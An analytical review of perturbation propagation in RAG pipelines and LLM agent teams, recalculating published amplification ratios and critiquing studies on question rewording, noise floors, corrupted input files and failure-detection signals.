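A mean of ratios gives great weight to pairs in which the input hardly changed. Suppose a stage's output differs by 0.20 in each of two pairs, while its input differs by 0.02 in one pair and 0.50 in the other. The ratios are 10 and 0.4, and their mean is 5.2, which suggests strong amplification. Dividing the average output difference by the average input difference gives 0.20/0.26 = 0.77, which suggests damping.

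Nilayam and Nayak publish the noise floor of each stage in Q and in the DSPy chain, so we also calculated the ratio of averages, shown in the right-hand column.

| Link or path | Mean of ratios | Ratio of averages |
|---|---|---|
| Q: fast planner → company search | 3.64 | 1.56 |
| Q: company search → reranker | 4.09 | 1.91 |
| Q: reranker → generator | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Q: company search → generator | 1.51 | 0.63 |
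| Q: fast planner → generator | 3.04 | 0.99 |
| DSPy: first query → first search | 1.37 | 1.15 |
| DSPy: first query → second query | 3.23 | 1.34 |
| DSPy: second search → answer | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| DSPy: first query → answer | 1.19 | 0.50 |

The ratios for the damping links barely change, because their inputs usually differ by a lot and small denominators are rare. The ratios for the amplifying links fall by up to two thirds. Across the whole of Q, plans that differ by 0.180 lead to answers that differ by 0.178, so on average the variation stays about the same. Across the DSPy chain, the variation halves. Both would count as amplifiers under the published means of 3.04 and 1.19.

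The ratio of averages has limits too. It covers all pairs, including those where the earlier stage did not change, and it counts any variation the later stage adds by itself.

That last problem is severe for the link from the first query to the second. In the 156 pairs where the first queries were practically identical, the second queries already differed by 0.280 on average. The average for the other 1,344 pairs, calculated from the published averages, is about 0.316. So a difference of about 0.26 in the first query goes with an extra difference of only 0.036 in the second, a ratio of about 0.14 instead of 3.23. This estimate is rough because the two groups contain different questions, but it makes strong amplification at this link unlikely.

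Noise and small denominators could produce the whole 3.23. Suppose the second queries always differ by 0.28, however much the first queries differ. If the first queries differ by 0.02 in a fifth of pairs and by 0.32 in the rest, their average difference is 0.26, as observed. The ratios are then 14 and 0.875, and their mean is 0.2 × 14 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 3.5, which would look like strong amplification even though the first query has no influence on the second.

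Retrieval in the DSPy chain does not have this problem, because identical queries always returned identical passages. Its ratio of 1.15 to 1.37 is therefore the best-supported amplification in that system, although it compares a distance between texts with a distance between document lists.

The last link, from the second search to the answer, still damps differences after the correction. When the second search returned the same passages, the answers still differed by 0.083 on average. Subtracting this noise in the same way lowers the link's ratio to about 0.1.

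### Testing the product rule

If ratios multiply along a path, engineers can measure single links and predict how a change will affect the final output. Nilayam and Nayak checked whether ratios multiply on two paths in P. From the rewriter to the composer, they measured a ratio of 0.366, and the product of the single-link ratios was 0.356. From the classifier to the composer, they measured 0.879, and the product was 0.916.

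The first match is less informative than it looks. The 0.356 is the product of the link ratios along one of three routes, from the rewriter through retrieval and the planner to the composer (1.128 × 0.295 × 1.069). The route that skips the planner gives 0.353, and the one that skips retrieval gives 0.317. If the three contributions added up, the total would be 1.03, almost three times the measured value. Partial cancellation between routes could explain the gap. More likely, each link's ratio already includes some of the influence of the other routes because the stages varied together in these runs, in which case the rule matched the data partly by luck.

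The published tables for the other two systems allow further checks, which are also this report's own calculation.

| Path | Product of link ratios | Ratio measured directly |
|---|---|---|
| Q: fast planner → search → reranker → generator | 5.07 | 3.04 |
| Q: slow planner → search → reranker → generator | 4.77 | 1.92 |
| Q: search → reranker → generator | 1.40 | 1.51 |
| DSPy: first query → first search → second query | 1.13 | 3.23 |
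| DSPy: first query → second query → second search | 3.39 | 3.61 |
| DSPy: first query → all stages in order → answer | 0.33 | 1.19 |

The rule is accurate to within about 7% on two of the six paths. On the other four, it is off by a factor of 1.7 to 3.6, sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

In Q the product is too high. The difference between the search results is the numerator of one ratio and the denominator of the next, so a pair with very different search results has a high first ratio and a low second one. The product of the averages then exceeds the true ratio, as in the earlier example of questions that double a change at one stage and halve it at the next. Q also has a short path that bypasses some stages, but this would normally raise the directly measured ratio, so it probably doesn't explain why that ratio is lower than the product.

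In the DSPy chain, the product is too low because the averages leave out pairs whose inputs differ by 0.01 or less. The first query changed in 1,344 pairs, but the first search returned noticeably different passages in only 808. In the remaining 536 or so, the search removed the difference, but the second queries still differed by about 0.25 because the model that writes them is unstable. Those pairs raise the ratio measured from the first query to the second, but the ratio from the first search to the second query excludes them because the passages did not noticeably change.

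Average link ratios are therefore a poor way to predict what happens at the end of a chain, at least when the ratios come from accidental variation. Measuring the two ends directly avoids both errors in the multiplication, but it still needs a correction for noise.

### Changes of path

Ratios don't show whether a run took a different route, so Nilayam and Nayak count three kinds of divergence between two runs. Some output values may differ, the system may make a different decision, such as choosing another tool or branch, or it may call some stage a different number of times. A pair of runs can show more than one kind. In P, 76.3% of pairs differed only in output values.

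| Share of pairs with | P, nothing changed | P, rewriter swapped | Q, nothing changed | DSPy, nothing changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different decision | 12.9% | 37.5% | 25.1% | 0% |
| A different number of calls | 3.3% | 9.5% | 23.7% | 0% |
| A different set of stages | 16.2% | 46.9% | 20.6% | 0% |

The rate of different decisions was 37.5% with the rewriter's instructions swapped, about three times the 12.9% measured without a swap, but the swap may not explain the whole difference because the two figures come from different sets of questions. The 12.9% covers all 500, while the swap experiment used 115 that Nilayam and Nayak had selected because a decision in them seemed close to going the other way. Decisions on such questions probably differ more often even without a swap. If their rate without a swap were 25%, for example, the swap would add 12.5 percentage points instead of 24.6.

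The swaps were also large. The queries before and after differed by about 0.7 on average, far more than one would expect from replacing "holiday" with "vacation". The experiment therefore gives good evidence that a substantial change at the rewriter can redirect a run, but much less evidence about the effect of small changes.

Flipping the classifier's label for the type of message changed decisions in 36.5% of pairs, almost the same share as the rewriter swap. But the label flip changed the planner's outputs by about 0.27 and the composer's by about 0.53, while the rewriter swap changed the planner's outputs by only about 0.01. Counting path changes alone would not show that the two perturbations reached the composer in different ways.

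Two other perturbations altered the path more often, but mostly by design. Setting the web-search label to "certain" switches on an extra stage, and changed decisions in 75.9% of pairs. Forcing the verdict that there was enough information switches off retrieval, and did so in 63.4% of the pairs where the forced verdict differed from the original. These results confirm that the switches work, but provide little evidence about whether small changes grow.

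### The smallest change that alters the path

Nilayam and Nayak also look for a threshold, defined as the smallest difference in a stage's output that is associated with a different later decision. In the unperturbed runs of P, the planner's threshold was 0.102. For every other stage it was 0, because some runs took different paths even though that stage's outputs were identical. They conclude that the planner caused the path changes in these runs.

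In the swap experiments, the rewriter's threshold was about 0.25. The researchers treat this as an upper limit because few of the swaps produced a difference below 0.4. The threshold also depends on the number of runs because it is a minimum, which additional pairs can lower but not raise.

Near the threshold, they describe a sequence called "amplify-then-flip". The queries differ by about 0.225 and the retrieved documents by about 0.367. The planner's outputs then differ by only about 0.01, but that difference includes a changed category, which sends the run down another path. A monitor that flagged only large differences would flag the retrieved documents and miss the planner's output, where the change has its main consequence.

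The sequence is plausible, but the numbers are only loosely consistent. The 0.225 is slightly below the threshold of 0.25, under which no path changes should occur. The 0.01 is also surprisingly small, since one changed category would contribute 0.2 in a record of five equally weighted fields. The average could be 0.01 if the record has far more fields, if the category changed in only a few of the pairs, or if the decision was not among the compared fields.

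### How the search method affects the result

The DSPy experiment used two search methods on the same 500 questions. BM25 scores a passage by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. ColBERTv2 compares learned representations of the individual words, so it can match "holiday" with "vacation". Both searched only the passages supplied with each question, so the results could change less than they could in a search of a company's full archive.

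The strongest effects appeared with both search methods. The mean ratio from the first query to the second was 2.81 with BM25 and 3.23 with ColBERTv2, and from the second search to the answer it was 0.40 and 0.28, respectively. Three ratios near 1 were above 1 with one method and below 1 with the other. One of them was the ratio from the first query to the final answer, which was 0.95 with BM25 and 1.19 with ColBERTv2, so whether the whole chain counted as an amplifier depended on the search method.

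BM25 and ColBERTv2 differed most clearly at the link from the first query to its search results. The means were close, at 1.05 for BM25 and 1.37 for ColBERTv2, but the medians were 0.26 and 0.86. A typical change in the query therefore shrank to about a quarter of its size with BM25 but shrank only slightly with ColBERTv2. BM25 gives little weight to common words, so changing them may leave its ranking intact, while changing a rare word can replace several passages at once. That would explain why BM25's mean was four times its median.

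Whether BM25 is the safer choice depends on how the question is changed. Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, tested two versions of BM25 and two methods that compare embeddings, each with three small language models. BM25 was more robust to typing errors, while the embedding methods were more robust to unnecessary information in the question, as in a long sentence about the fame of the Cannes film festival that ends by asking for its dates. They measured how many relevant documents the search still found, which is closer to what users care about than whether the list changed.

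They also compared losses at each stage with losses in the final answers. On general questions, the final losses followed the search's losses more closely than the language model's. On biomedical questions, this was true only for typing errors. When biomedical questions were padded, vague or more formal, the final losses followed the language model's more closely, even when it had the right documents. All of these correlations were weak, with none above 0.4 in the combination they discuss in most detail. The stage that causes the most trouble therefore seems to depend on the type of rewording and the subject.

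### Removing the reranker and other repairs

In Q, the reranker was the least stable stage. Its outputs differed by 0.538 between runs with the same input, about twice as much as those of the next stage, company search. Its link to the generator had a ratio of 0.341, so most of this variation did not carry over to the generator's output. Nilayam and Nayak suspected that the reranker was adding variation without much benefit. When the team ran the system without it, quality did not fall, so they removed it permanently. They report better and more consistent answers, and a shorter wait because each question needs one fewer model call.

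The ratios alone could not justify removing the reranker, so the test without it was essential. A reranker could put the one useful document at the top every time and shuffle the rest. Its lists would differ a lot, but the generator's output would rightly change little. That reranker would have the same high noise and low ratio as a useless one. Nilayam and Nayak give no figures for the improvement in quality or consistency.

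Small differences in the output of P's planner could send the same question to composers that behaved in opposite ways. To fix this, the team added a mixed type of response for borderline cases and adjusted the planner's instructions to prefer it. Runs of the same question then followed the same path more often. The two repairs widen the region between two decisions, so a small change is less likely to have a drastic effect.

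Before QUIVER existed, the team had also made the rewriter produce several different queries at once and merged the results so that one unlucky wording would matter less. All the measurements of P come from the system with this change, and its link from rewriter to retrieval still had a mean ratio above 1. There are no measurements from the earlier version, so how much the extra queries helped is unknown.

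In a fourth case, someone had raised the number of retrieved documents from 10 to 20 without updating the reference answers in the test data, so three stages seemed to perform worse than they did. The team noticed because the mismatch affected only the fields that referred to documents.

### Other studies of reworded questions

Nilayam and Nayak's runs mostly repeat the same question, so they can't directly show the effect of rewording it. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), a study from Capital One and the University of Maryland, tests this with five rewordings per question.

 

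In the Capital One and Maryland study, the model that reworded the questions was shown the correct answers so that the rewordings would keep their meaning. Without the answers, many rewordings drifted into different questions. A search then retrieved five Wikipedia passages for each wording, and a model with 8 billion parameters answered from them.

On HotpotQA, the passages for two wordings of a question overlapped by 46% on average. The share of exactly correct answers barely changed, from 37.0% for the original questions to 36.4% for the rewordings, but a second model judged only 62.5% of answer pairs to be consistent. Accuracy can stay stable while answers change because rewording can replace one wrong answer with another, or gain a correct answer on one question and lose one on another.

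To find out how much of this inconsistency came from the search, the study gave the answering model the same passages for every wording of a question. Consistency rose to 71.9%, so the share of answer pairs that disagreed fell from 37.5% with separate searches to 28.1%. The search therefore accounts for about a quarter of the disagreement, and by the same calculation for between a quarter and a half on the study's other five question sets. The rest comes from how the answering model responds to the wording.

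The effect of the search depended strongly on how much the passages changed. On a set of real Google queries, giving all wordings of a question the same passages raised consistency by 25.5 percentage points when the wordings had originally found mostly different passages, but by only 4.3 points when the passages had largely overlapped. This supports the finding that answer-writing stages absorb many changes in documents, but shows that they don't absorb all of them.

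Systems that decide when to search have more opportunities to diverge. For *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026), Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues asked people to reword 600 questions twice each. In up to 55% of cases, at least one rewording changed a model's decision about whether to search.

When the system searched several times, its later queries differed more from the ones it wrote for the original wording. One question asked which of two films had the director who was born earlier. When a person reworded it more clumsily, the first two queries were almost identical to the original ones, with similarities of 0.99 and 1.00. The third had a similarity of 0.85 and the fourth only 0.13, because the model had begun to look for a Korean film. Both later searches missed the evidence.

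Jang and colleagues also found that, on average, searches missed the relevant documents more often as queries drifted. With embedding-based search, their larger model's accuracy fell from 59.2% to 43.4% when people reworded the multi-step questions. This drop shows that the rewordings did harm, but the drift is harder to attribute to them because the similarity scores include the noise floor, and the DSPy chain's second queries differed considerably even when its first queries were the same.

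Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, did measure that floor, using 2026 models from OpenAI and Anthropic with live web search. They asked for product recommendations, such as the best customer-management software. The lists of recommended brands overlapped by 50% to 61% between two runs of an identical question, and by 29% when the question was superficially reworded. As distances, these are 0.39 to 0.50 and 0.71, so more than half of the difference would have appeared without any rewording. The comparison is approximate because the two figures come from different sets of questions. The researchers work for a company, Unusual, and use the result to criticise commercial tools that track brands with a fixed set of questions.

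## Rewording the question an agent is asked

*AgentDiff*, by Liyun Zhang and Jiayi Guo, tests whether an agent's answer is more likely to change when a question is reworded or when only its layout changes, and compares the agents' reasoning step by step. It found that rewording changes answers more often. That direction is plausible, but other figures in the paper suggest a much smaller effect than the headline number. In the model whose reasoning was examined most closely, the differences mostly disappeared before the final answer.

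### Five edits that keep the right answer

Zhang and Guo make five versions of each question. This table applies their rules to an invented example: "Mara has $20. Notebooks cost $3 each. Mara buys 4 notebooks. How much money does she have left?"

| Edit | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Rewrite the whole question | "If Mara starts with $20 and gets 4 notebooks at $3 each, how much does she still have?" |
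| Synonyms | Replace two or three common verbs or adjectives | "Mara possesses $20. Notebooks cost $3 each. Mara purchases 4 notebooks. How much money does she have left?" |
| Reordering | Move the statements but not the question | "Notebooks cost $3 each. Mara has $20. Mara buys 4 notebooks. How much money does she have left?" |
| Formatting | Turn statements into a list | The same three statements as bullet points, with the question on its own line |
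| Distractor | Add an irrelevant sentence | The original plus "It is raining outside." |

The first two edits are rewordings, and the other three change only the presentation. All five should leave the right answer, $8, unchanged. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters writes the paraphrases and synonym versions. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model then compares each one with the original question and its reference answer, and rejects any that would change the answer. Fixed rules produce the presentation edits, and a program checks that all numbers, units and question words are still there.

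Ten models answer the questions. Seven have 1 to 9 billion parameters, and the other three, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, are larger. Each model answers school arithmetic problems, competition mathematics problems and HotpotQA questions in two formats. In the chain-of-thought format, the model writes out its reasoning and then an answer. Only the ReAct format resembles a working agent. In it, the model alternates between reasoning and actions, such as a search, and reads the result of each action.

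The study tests 60 combinations of ten models, three benchmarks and two formats. Eight more repeat some of these with rewordings written by other models. In total, there are 1,530 runs of original questions and about 11,150 runs of edited ones. These totals don't quite fit the description, because five versions of each of 1,530 questions would give at most 7,650 runs.

### The gap between rewordings and presentation edits

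The inconsistency rate is the share of edited questions for which the agent's answer differs from its answer to the original, whether or not either answer is right. If 6 out of 20 paraphrases change the answer, the rate for paraphrases is 30%. Zhang and Guo take the average rate for the two rewordings and subtract the average rate for the three presentation edits.

A paraphrase usually changes far more characters than a bullet list does, so the researchers compared edits of similar size. They sorted the edited questions in each combination into ten groups by the amount of text changed, and took equal numbers of rewordings and presentation edits from each group. After this matching, rewordings changed the answer 19.7 percentage points more often than presentation edits did, and the gap was positive in 64 of the 68 combinations. Three other measures of edit size gave gaps between 19.0 and 20.9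 points. Without the Qwen models, the gap was 11.1 points across 48 combinations.

These two averages imply a gap of about 40 points in the remaining 20 combinations, all with Qwen models of 3 or 7 billion parameters. Models of the same family and sizes also wrote and checked most of the rewordings. Zhang and Guo had set aside a larger Qwen model, with 14 billion parameters, to test their prediction that capable models show the gap on arithmetic and HotpotQA but not on competition mathematics. Its gap was only 1.1 points where they had predicted a gap and 0.4 points where they had predicted none. The prediction looks successful in the paper mainly because the statistical test pools these six new combinations with 28 earlier ones.

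A more serious problem is that those 28 combinations seem to contradict the main result. The gap was positive in only 14 of them and averaged 4.7 points. If they are among the 68 combinations in the main result, at least 14 of the 68 must have no positive gap, but the main result has only four such cases. An appendix also gives a fitted formula that predicts the gap from a model's accuracy, the benchmark and the format. The formula can't give a gap above about 13 points, so it can't have been fitted to data with an average gap of 19.7. The paper therefore seems to contain at least two incompatible sets of measurements, and doesn't explain why they differ.

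Errors in the rewordings could also inflate the gap. If the small Qwen model turns "4 notebooks at $3 each" into "4 notebooks for $3", the right answer changes from $8 to $17. If the checking model misses this and the agent correctly answers $17, the study counts the agent as inconsistent. The drifting rewordings in the Capital One and Maryland study show that this risk is realistic. It is lower for presentation edits because they follow fixed rules.

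Zhang and Guo had MiMo-v2.5-Pro re-evaluate 1,486 decisions by the Qwen judge, and the two models agreed only moderately. With MiMo's decisions, rewordings had the larger effect in only 20 of 36 combinations. They also compared rewordings written by different models on eight combinations. The gaps correlated at 0.79 between the two Qwen writers, but at only 0.34 between the smaller Qwen writer and MiMo. The effect of rewording thus seems to depend considerably on which model does it.

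On this evidence, 11.1 points is a better guide than 19.7 to how other models respond, and even 11.1 may be too high.

### Reasoning that diverges after the same first action

To find out where the runs separate, Zhang and Guo took 1,800 runs of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and compared its reasoning text at each step with the same step for the original question. At step 1, the similarity was about the same after rewordings and after presentation edits. From step 2 onwards, it was 5.6 to 10.5 percentage points lower after rewordings. The researchers call this "stealth divergence" because someone who monitors only the agent's first action would miss it.

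They also measured cascade depth, the number of consecutive steps after the first difference that match no later step of the original run. If the runs first differ at step 2, and steps 3 and 4 have no match but step 5 does, the depth is 2. Rewordings increased the depth by 0.17 steps on average, or one extra step in every six runs. In the original ten models, the increase was 0.38 steps for arithmetic and 0.04 for competition mathematics. For HotpotQA, the depth was 0.17 steps lower after rewordings, though this could easily be due to chance.

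These results suggest that once the agent's reasoning had changed direction, it usually stayed different but didn't move much further away. The similarity gap widened from 5.6 points at step 2 to 9.3 at step 3, then was 8.8 at step 4. If it had kept growing by the same factor, it would have reached about 15 points at step 4. The agent corrected its course in only 2.4% of runs after rewordings and 2.0% after presentation edits.

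Despite this difference, the same model changed its answers only about one point more often after rewordings than after presentation edits. It seems to have reached the same result by different reasoning, much as the composer in the holiday example wrote nearly the same answer from different documents. Zhang and Guo argue that the divergence in reasoning explains the large gap in answers, but this model's reasoning diverged without a large gap in its answers.

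Part of the divergence may only be a difference in vocabulary. The basic version of cascade depth treats two steps as different unless their text is identical apart from spaces. An agent that reads "purchases" may write "purchases" in its reasoning, so a rewording can make steps differ even when the calculation is the same. But vocabulary can't easily explain why the gap was missing at step 1, where an agent is most likely to repeat the question. With a looser comparison of wording on the arithmetic problems, the increase in depth was still between 0.24 and 0.66 steps.

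### No repeated runs of unchanged questions

Zhang and Guo report no repeated runs of the original questions, so their study doesn't show how often answers change without any edit. Suppose an agent changes 20% of its answers between identical runs, presentation edits have no effect, and rewordings change a quarter of the answers that would otherwise have stayed the same. The inconsistency rates would be 20% for presentation edits and 40% for rewordings. The 20-point gap would be a real effect of rewording, because noise raises both rates, but half of the 40% would be noise.

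The missing baseline therefore weakens the comparison between the two types of edit less than it weakens other conclusions. Without it, the study can't show how often a rewording changes an answer that would otherwise have stayed the same, or whether presentation edits have any effect. It also can't give a sensitivity ratio for the steps, which requires knowing how similar the reasoning would be in two runs of the same question.

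Runs can also diverge at step 2 when the question's wording stays the same. When Mehta repeated identical HotpotQA questions at a temperature of 0.7, runs of Llama 3.1 70B had diverged by step 2 on 50.5% of the questions. Runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had done so on only 4% to 6%. Mehta suggests that the first search query largely determines the rest of the run. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, 60% of first divergences between repeated runs occurred within the first two steps.

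In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave three models 150 requests that each required the right tool calls with the right details. As a baseline, they ran each unchanged prompt ten times at temperature zero. They then tried four small changes, such as removing extra spaces, putting labels around the request or adding a general instruction to use the tools. Average accuracy moved by at most two points, but they report that the edits caused 11 to 58 times as much variation as repeated runs.

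That comparison is misleading. For repeated runs, the study measures how much the average score over 150 tasks varies, while for edited prompts it measures how much the results of single tasks vary. An average over 150 independent tasks varies about 12 times less than a single task does. The published figures also allow a direct comparison, based on how often one of two runs succeeds at a task and the other fails:

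| Model | Same prompt twice | Two versions of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.3% | 3.5% |

The edits clearly affected the smallest model, moderately affected Gemini, and had no visible effect on Llama 3.3 70B beyond the noise. Whether presentation matters therefore depends on the model. These were single requests, so they show how a change enters a run but not what happens to it over many steps.

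The analysis also has to keep the baseline separate from the edited versions. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026) tests seven models on eight versions of each problem, one of which is the unchanged original. Its percentages of stable responses match a total of 152 cases (19 problems times eight versions), so they seem to include the originals. By this measure, the smaller of two Qwen3 models was more stable than the larger one (79.6% against 69.7%), while the larger of the two Hermes models was more stable than the smaller one (67.1% against 50.7%). With only 19 problems, this is weak evidence that size affects stability in either direction.

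### Rewording with stronger agents

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest test on stronger agents. It covers 15 models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning, and the τ-bench subset has 26 airline customer-service tasks. Each agent attempted every task five times unchanged and also attempted five rewordings of it, which GPT-4o wrote in the style of hurried users, with typing errors and abbreviations. The researchers divided accuracy on the reworded tasks by accuracy on the unchanged ones.

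Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several models lost much more on GAIA. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA shows that the agents kept between 66% and 100% of their accuracy. The five most accurate agents kept 88% on average, compared with 77% for the five least accurate, but there were large exceptions. One agent's accuracy fell from 68.5% to about 53%, while another with an original accuracy of only 34.4% lost none.

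Princeton University's *Agent* page lists GPT-5.5's accuracy on GAIA as 62.8%. When the questions were reworded, the model kept 91% of that accuracy, a loss of about six points. It lost no accuracy on the customer-service tasks, according to Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the two benchmarks differ because a reworded airline request still leads to one of a few valid sequences of tool calls. On GAIA, an agent that understands a question slightly differently may choose another search strategy, and the misunderstanding may then grow over later steps. They compared final accuracy rather than the agents' individual steps, so this explanation is untested. If it is right, an agent's freedom to choose its path matters more than the number of steps.

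The repeated runs also show that comparing one clean run with one reworded run, as *AgentDiff* does, is misleading. Based on the published consistency scores, when GPT-5.5 attempted the same unchanged GAIA task twice, one attempt was right and the other wrong in about 25% of cases. Across all 15 agents, the figure ranged from 10% to 26%. Comparing average accuracy is fairer because random gains and losses largely cancel out.

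Some rewordings may make a task easier. One of the study's example questions asks for the population of the capital of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower. A rewording mentions both France and Paris, which gives away two of the steps. Such help can offset harm from other rewordings, and the published scores don't show net gains because they are capped at 100%.

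## Corrupted documents in a team of specialised agents

Rewording a question preserves the information an agent needs to answer it, but misreading a file can lose that information. Software that extracts text from a scan can misread a digit, and a spreadsheet reader can put figures under the wrong heading. In *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems*, Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra (2026) introduced such faults and recorded how a team of agents handled them. The team still reached the same answer in about half of the runs where it took a different path, but its answer changed in about three quarters of the runs where it kept to its usual path.

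### The team and the damaged files

The 32 tasks come from GAIA, and each includes at least one file, such as a spreadsheet, a report, a picture or a recording. A language model acts as coordinator, reading a shared workspace and deciding which agent works next. Specialist agents handle tables, documents, images and audio, while others run calculations, check claims against the files and write the final answer. All the agents write their results to the workspace, so a figure that one agent misreads can reach the whole team.

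The researchers ran the team with GPT-5-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 235B. They compared 614 corrupted runs, about six per combination of task and model, with clean runs of the same tasks. Each corrupted run used the same instructions, tools, retry rules and random seeds as its clean counterpart. They mostly altered the extracted content rather than the original file, because extraction errors are more common in practice than damaged files.

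| File | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Table | Swapped columns, wrong labels, symbols in number cells, duplicate rows, irrelevant columns, changed units |
| Document | Misread letters, altered numbers, redacted passages, shuffled paragraphs, garbled characters, missing sections |
| Image | Blur, visual noise, low resolution, a covered area, low contrast, a watermark |
| Audio | Background noise, changed speed, muffled high frequencies |

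In slides for a talk on the study, Mazhar and colleagues give two examples of corruption: the letters "ri" misread as "n", and metres turned into kilometres. Unit errors like the second are hard to notice because a column of lengths in the wrong unit is still a valid column of numbers, so a program will use it in calculations without showing an error message.

### Where two runs part

To compare two traces, the researchers reduce each event to a short label, such as which agent the coordinator chose, or which tool ran and whether it succeeded. The labels leave out the wording. The distance between two traces is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence of labels into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence. In this invented example, the two runs are lined up event by event:

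| Clean run | Corrupted run |
|---|---|
| Coordinator picks data analyst | Coordinator picks data analyst |
| Table reader succeeds | Table reader succeeds |
| – | Coordinator picks fact checker |
| – | Web search succeeds |
| Coordinator picks computation agent | Coordinator picks computation agent |
| Python succeeds | Python succeeds |
| Coordinator picks writer | Coordinator picks writer |
| Final answer | Final answer |

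The corrupted run has two extra events and eight in total, so the distance is 2/8 = 0.25. The first divergence is at the third event. Loops can make this position ambiguous. If the corrupted run had instead repeated the first two events, either pass could count as the extra one, so the first divergence could be at the first event or the third.

Mazhar and colleagues interpret a divergence in the first tenth of a run as a sign that the agents could not read the file properly. A divergence after the first 30% suggests that the fault got through the reading stage and disrupted a later calculation or comparison. Corrupted audio typically changed the agents' path early, while the timing for corrupted documents varied widely.

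The first divergence marks when a fault becomes visible in the path, which may be long after the fault entered. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), an analysis of failed agent runs, found a median of 8.5 steps between a misread observation and its first symptom, based on only ten cases.

The path also varies without any corruption. The researchers repeated the clean run five times on 20 of the tasks. The mean distance between runs was 0.05 and the median was 0.0, so at least half of the pairs of runs followed the same path. The reported spread implies that about a quarter differed by at least 0.12, or about one event in eight.

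This noise floor is low for GAIA. In Princeton University's repeated runs of 15 agents on all 165 questions, the average edit distance between action sequences ranged from 0.21 to 0.47. Those agents could choose any action at any point, whereas Mazhar and colleagues' coordinator picks from a short list of specialists.

### Four outcomes

Each corrupted run either kept or changed its path, and either kept or changed its answer.

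| | Same answer as clean run | Different answer |
|---|---|---|
| Same path | 4.5% (unaffected) | 15.3% (silent corruption) |
| Different path | 40.3% (detour with recovery) | 39.9% (both changed) |

In silent corruption, a run follows its normal route at normal cost but gives a wrong result. In one image task, adding a watermark to the picture did not change which agents the coordinator chose, their order or the tools they called, but the final list of fractions was missing some entries.

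A spreadsheet task had the opposite result. The researchers put symbols into cells meant to contain only numbers, and the calculation no longer worked as usual. The agents took nine steps instead of three, running Python several more times and checking facts, but reached the same correct answer as in the clean run. Cleaning the cells before any agent used them would have avoided much of the extra work.

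The table shows that runs that changed path were less likely to change their answer. Half of the 80.2% of runs that changed path also changed their answer, compared with 77% of the 19.8% that kept their path. The two cases suggest that this is because some corruption is easier to notice. Stray symbols in a number column cause visible problems, so the agents investigate and can often repair the damage, whereas nothing about the watermarked image led them to check it.

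Every run in the table had a corrupted file, so these results do not make an ordinary-looking run suspicious in everyday use. Most real files are probably readable, and runs on them usually keep both their path and their answer.

Among the runs that changed path, 80.6% used different agents or tools or a different order, 37.4% went on longer, and 25.3% stopped early. These figures overlap because a run can fall into more than one group. Early stopping was typical of audio tasks, where the team had nothing to work with once transcription failed. GPT-5-mini took a detour and recovered in 48.6% of runs, compared with 38.3% for Qwen3 and 35.4% for Llama.

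### What recovery costs

The token ratio is the number of tokens in the corrupted run divided by the number in the clean run. Runs with silent corruption had a median ratio of 1.0, so they typically used no more tokens than clean runs. Runs that took a detour and recovered had a median of 1.5, with the middle half between 1.08 and 2.49. When both the path and the answer changed, the median was 0.71 for runs that stopped early and 2.1 for runs that went on longer.

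A failed run can therefore cost less than a normal run, the same or twice as much. Of the runs that cost more than twice the normal amount, 83.7% were wrong, compared with 76.2% of those that cost less than 1.2 times the normal amount. The paper's headline figures make this difference look larger because they report the first group as 16.3% correct and the second as 76.2% incorrect.

Token use on correct and incorrect answers overlaps in the same way when nothing has been corrupted. In *Do More Agents Help?* (2026), a team of agents discussed 371 school arithmetic problems, using a median of 65,361 tokens on the problems it got right and 70,624 on those it got wrong.

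### Guards that watch for trouble

Many agent systems have guards that detect failed tools, limit retries or cap spending. Silent corruption triggers none of them, because no tool fails and the run costs the usual amount. These guards can also interrupt a team that is repairing the damage. At least a quarter of the detours that ended in recovery cost 2.49 times the normal amount or more, so a cap at twice the normal cost would have stopped them.

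A guard in a working system also lacks the clean run that the researchers had for comparison, so it can't detect that a path has changed. It can only detect that a run is long, expensive or full of errors compared with other runs.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tested how well such signals separate failed runs from successful ones in customer-service agents. The failed runs did not crash, and most failed because the agent gave up too early. The number of steps had an AUROC of 0.72 and transcript length had 0.64, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Tool errors reached 0.68 on a smaller set of runs. A language model that judged whether each run had succeeded scored 0.43.

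These signals are weak, but cost can still help decide which runs a person should review first. Mazhar and colleagues therefore go too far if "fundamentally insufficient" means that cost has no value in a monitor. The signals do need adjusting to each kind of task. In Naagarajan and Streif's data, failed runs were longer than successful ones for an airline and slightly shorter for a shop. Their best signal compares the model's internal activity with that of successful runs, and its score fell from 0.79 to 0.62 when they counted only failures without tool errors. A run that finishes normally with a wrong figure is probably even harder to detect, because it doesn't stop early.

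Catching silent corruption requires checking the content, such as whether a length is plausible in the stated unit, using a source other than the damaged extraction. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on files built to be misread. The model compared an inflated invoice total with the individual items and accepted it because they agreed, but the extraction had inflated the items too.

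### What counts as recovery

In the four-outcome table, recovery means that the corrupted run gave the same answer as the clean run, whether or not that answer was right. A team therefore counts as recovered if it gave the same wrong answer on both the clean and corrupted files, but not if it was wrong on the clean file and right on the corrupted one.

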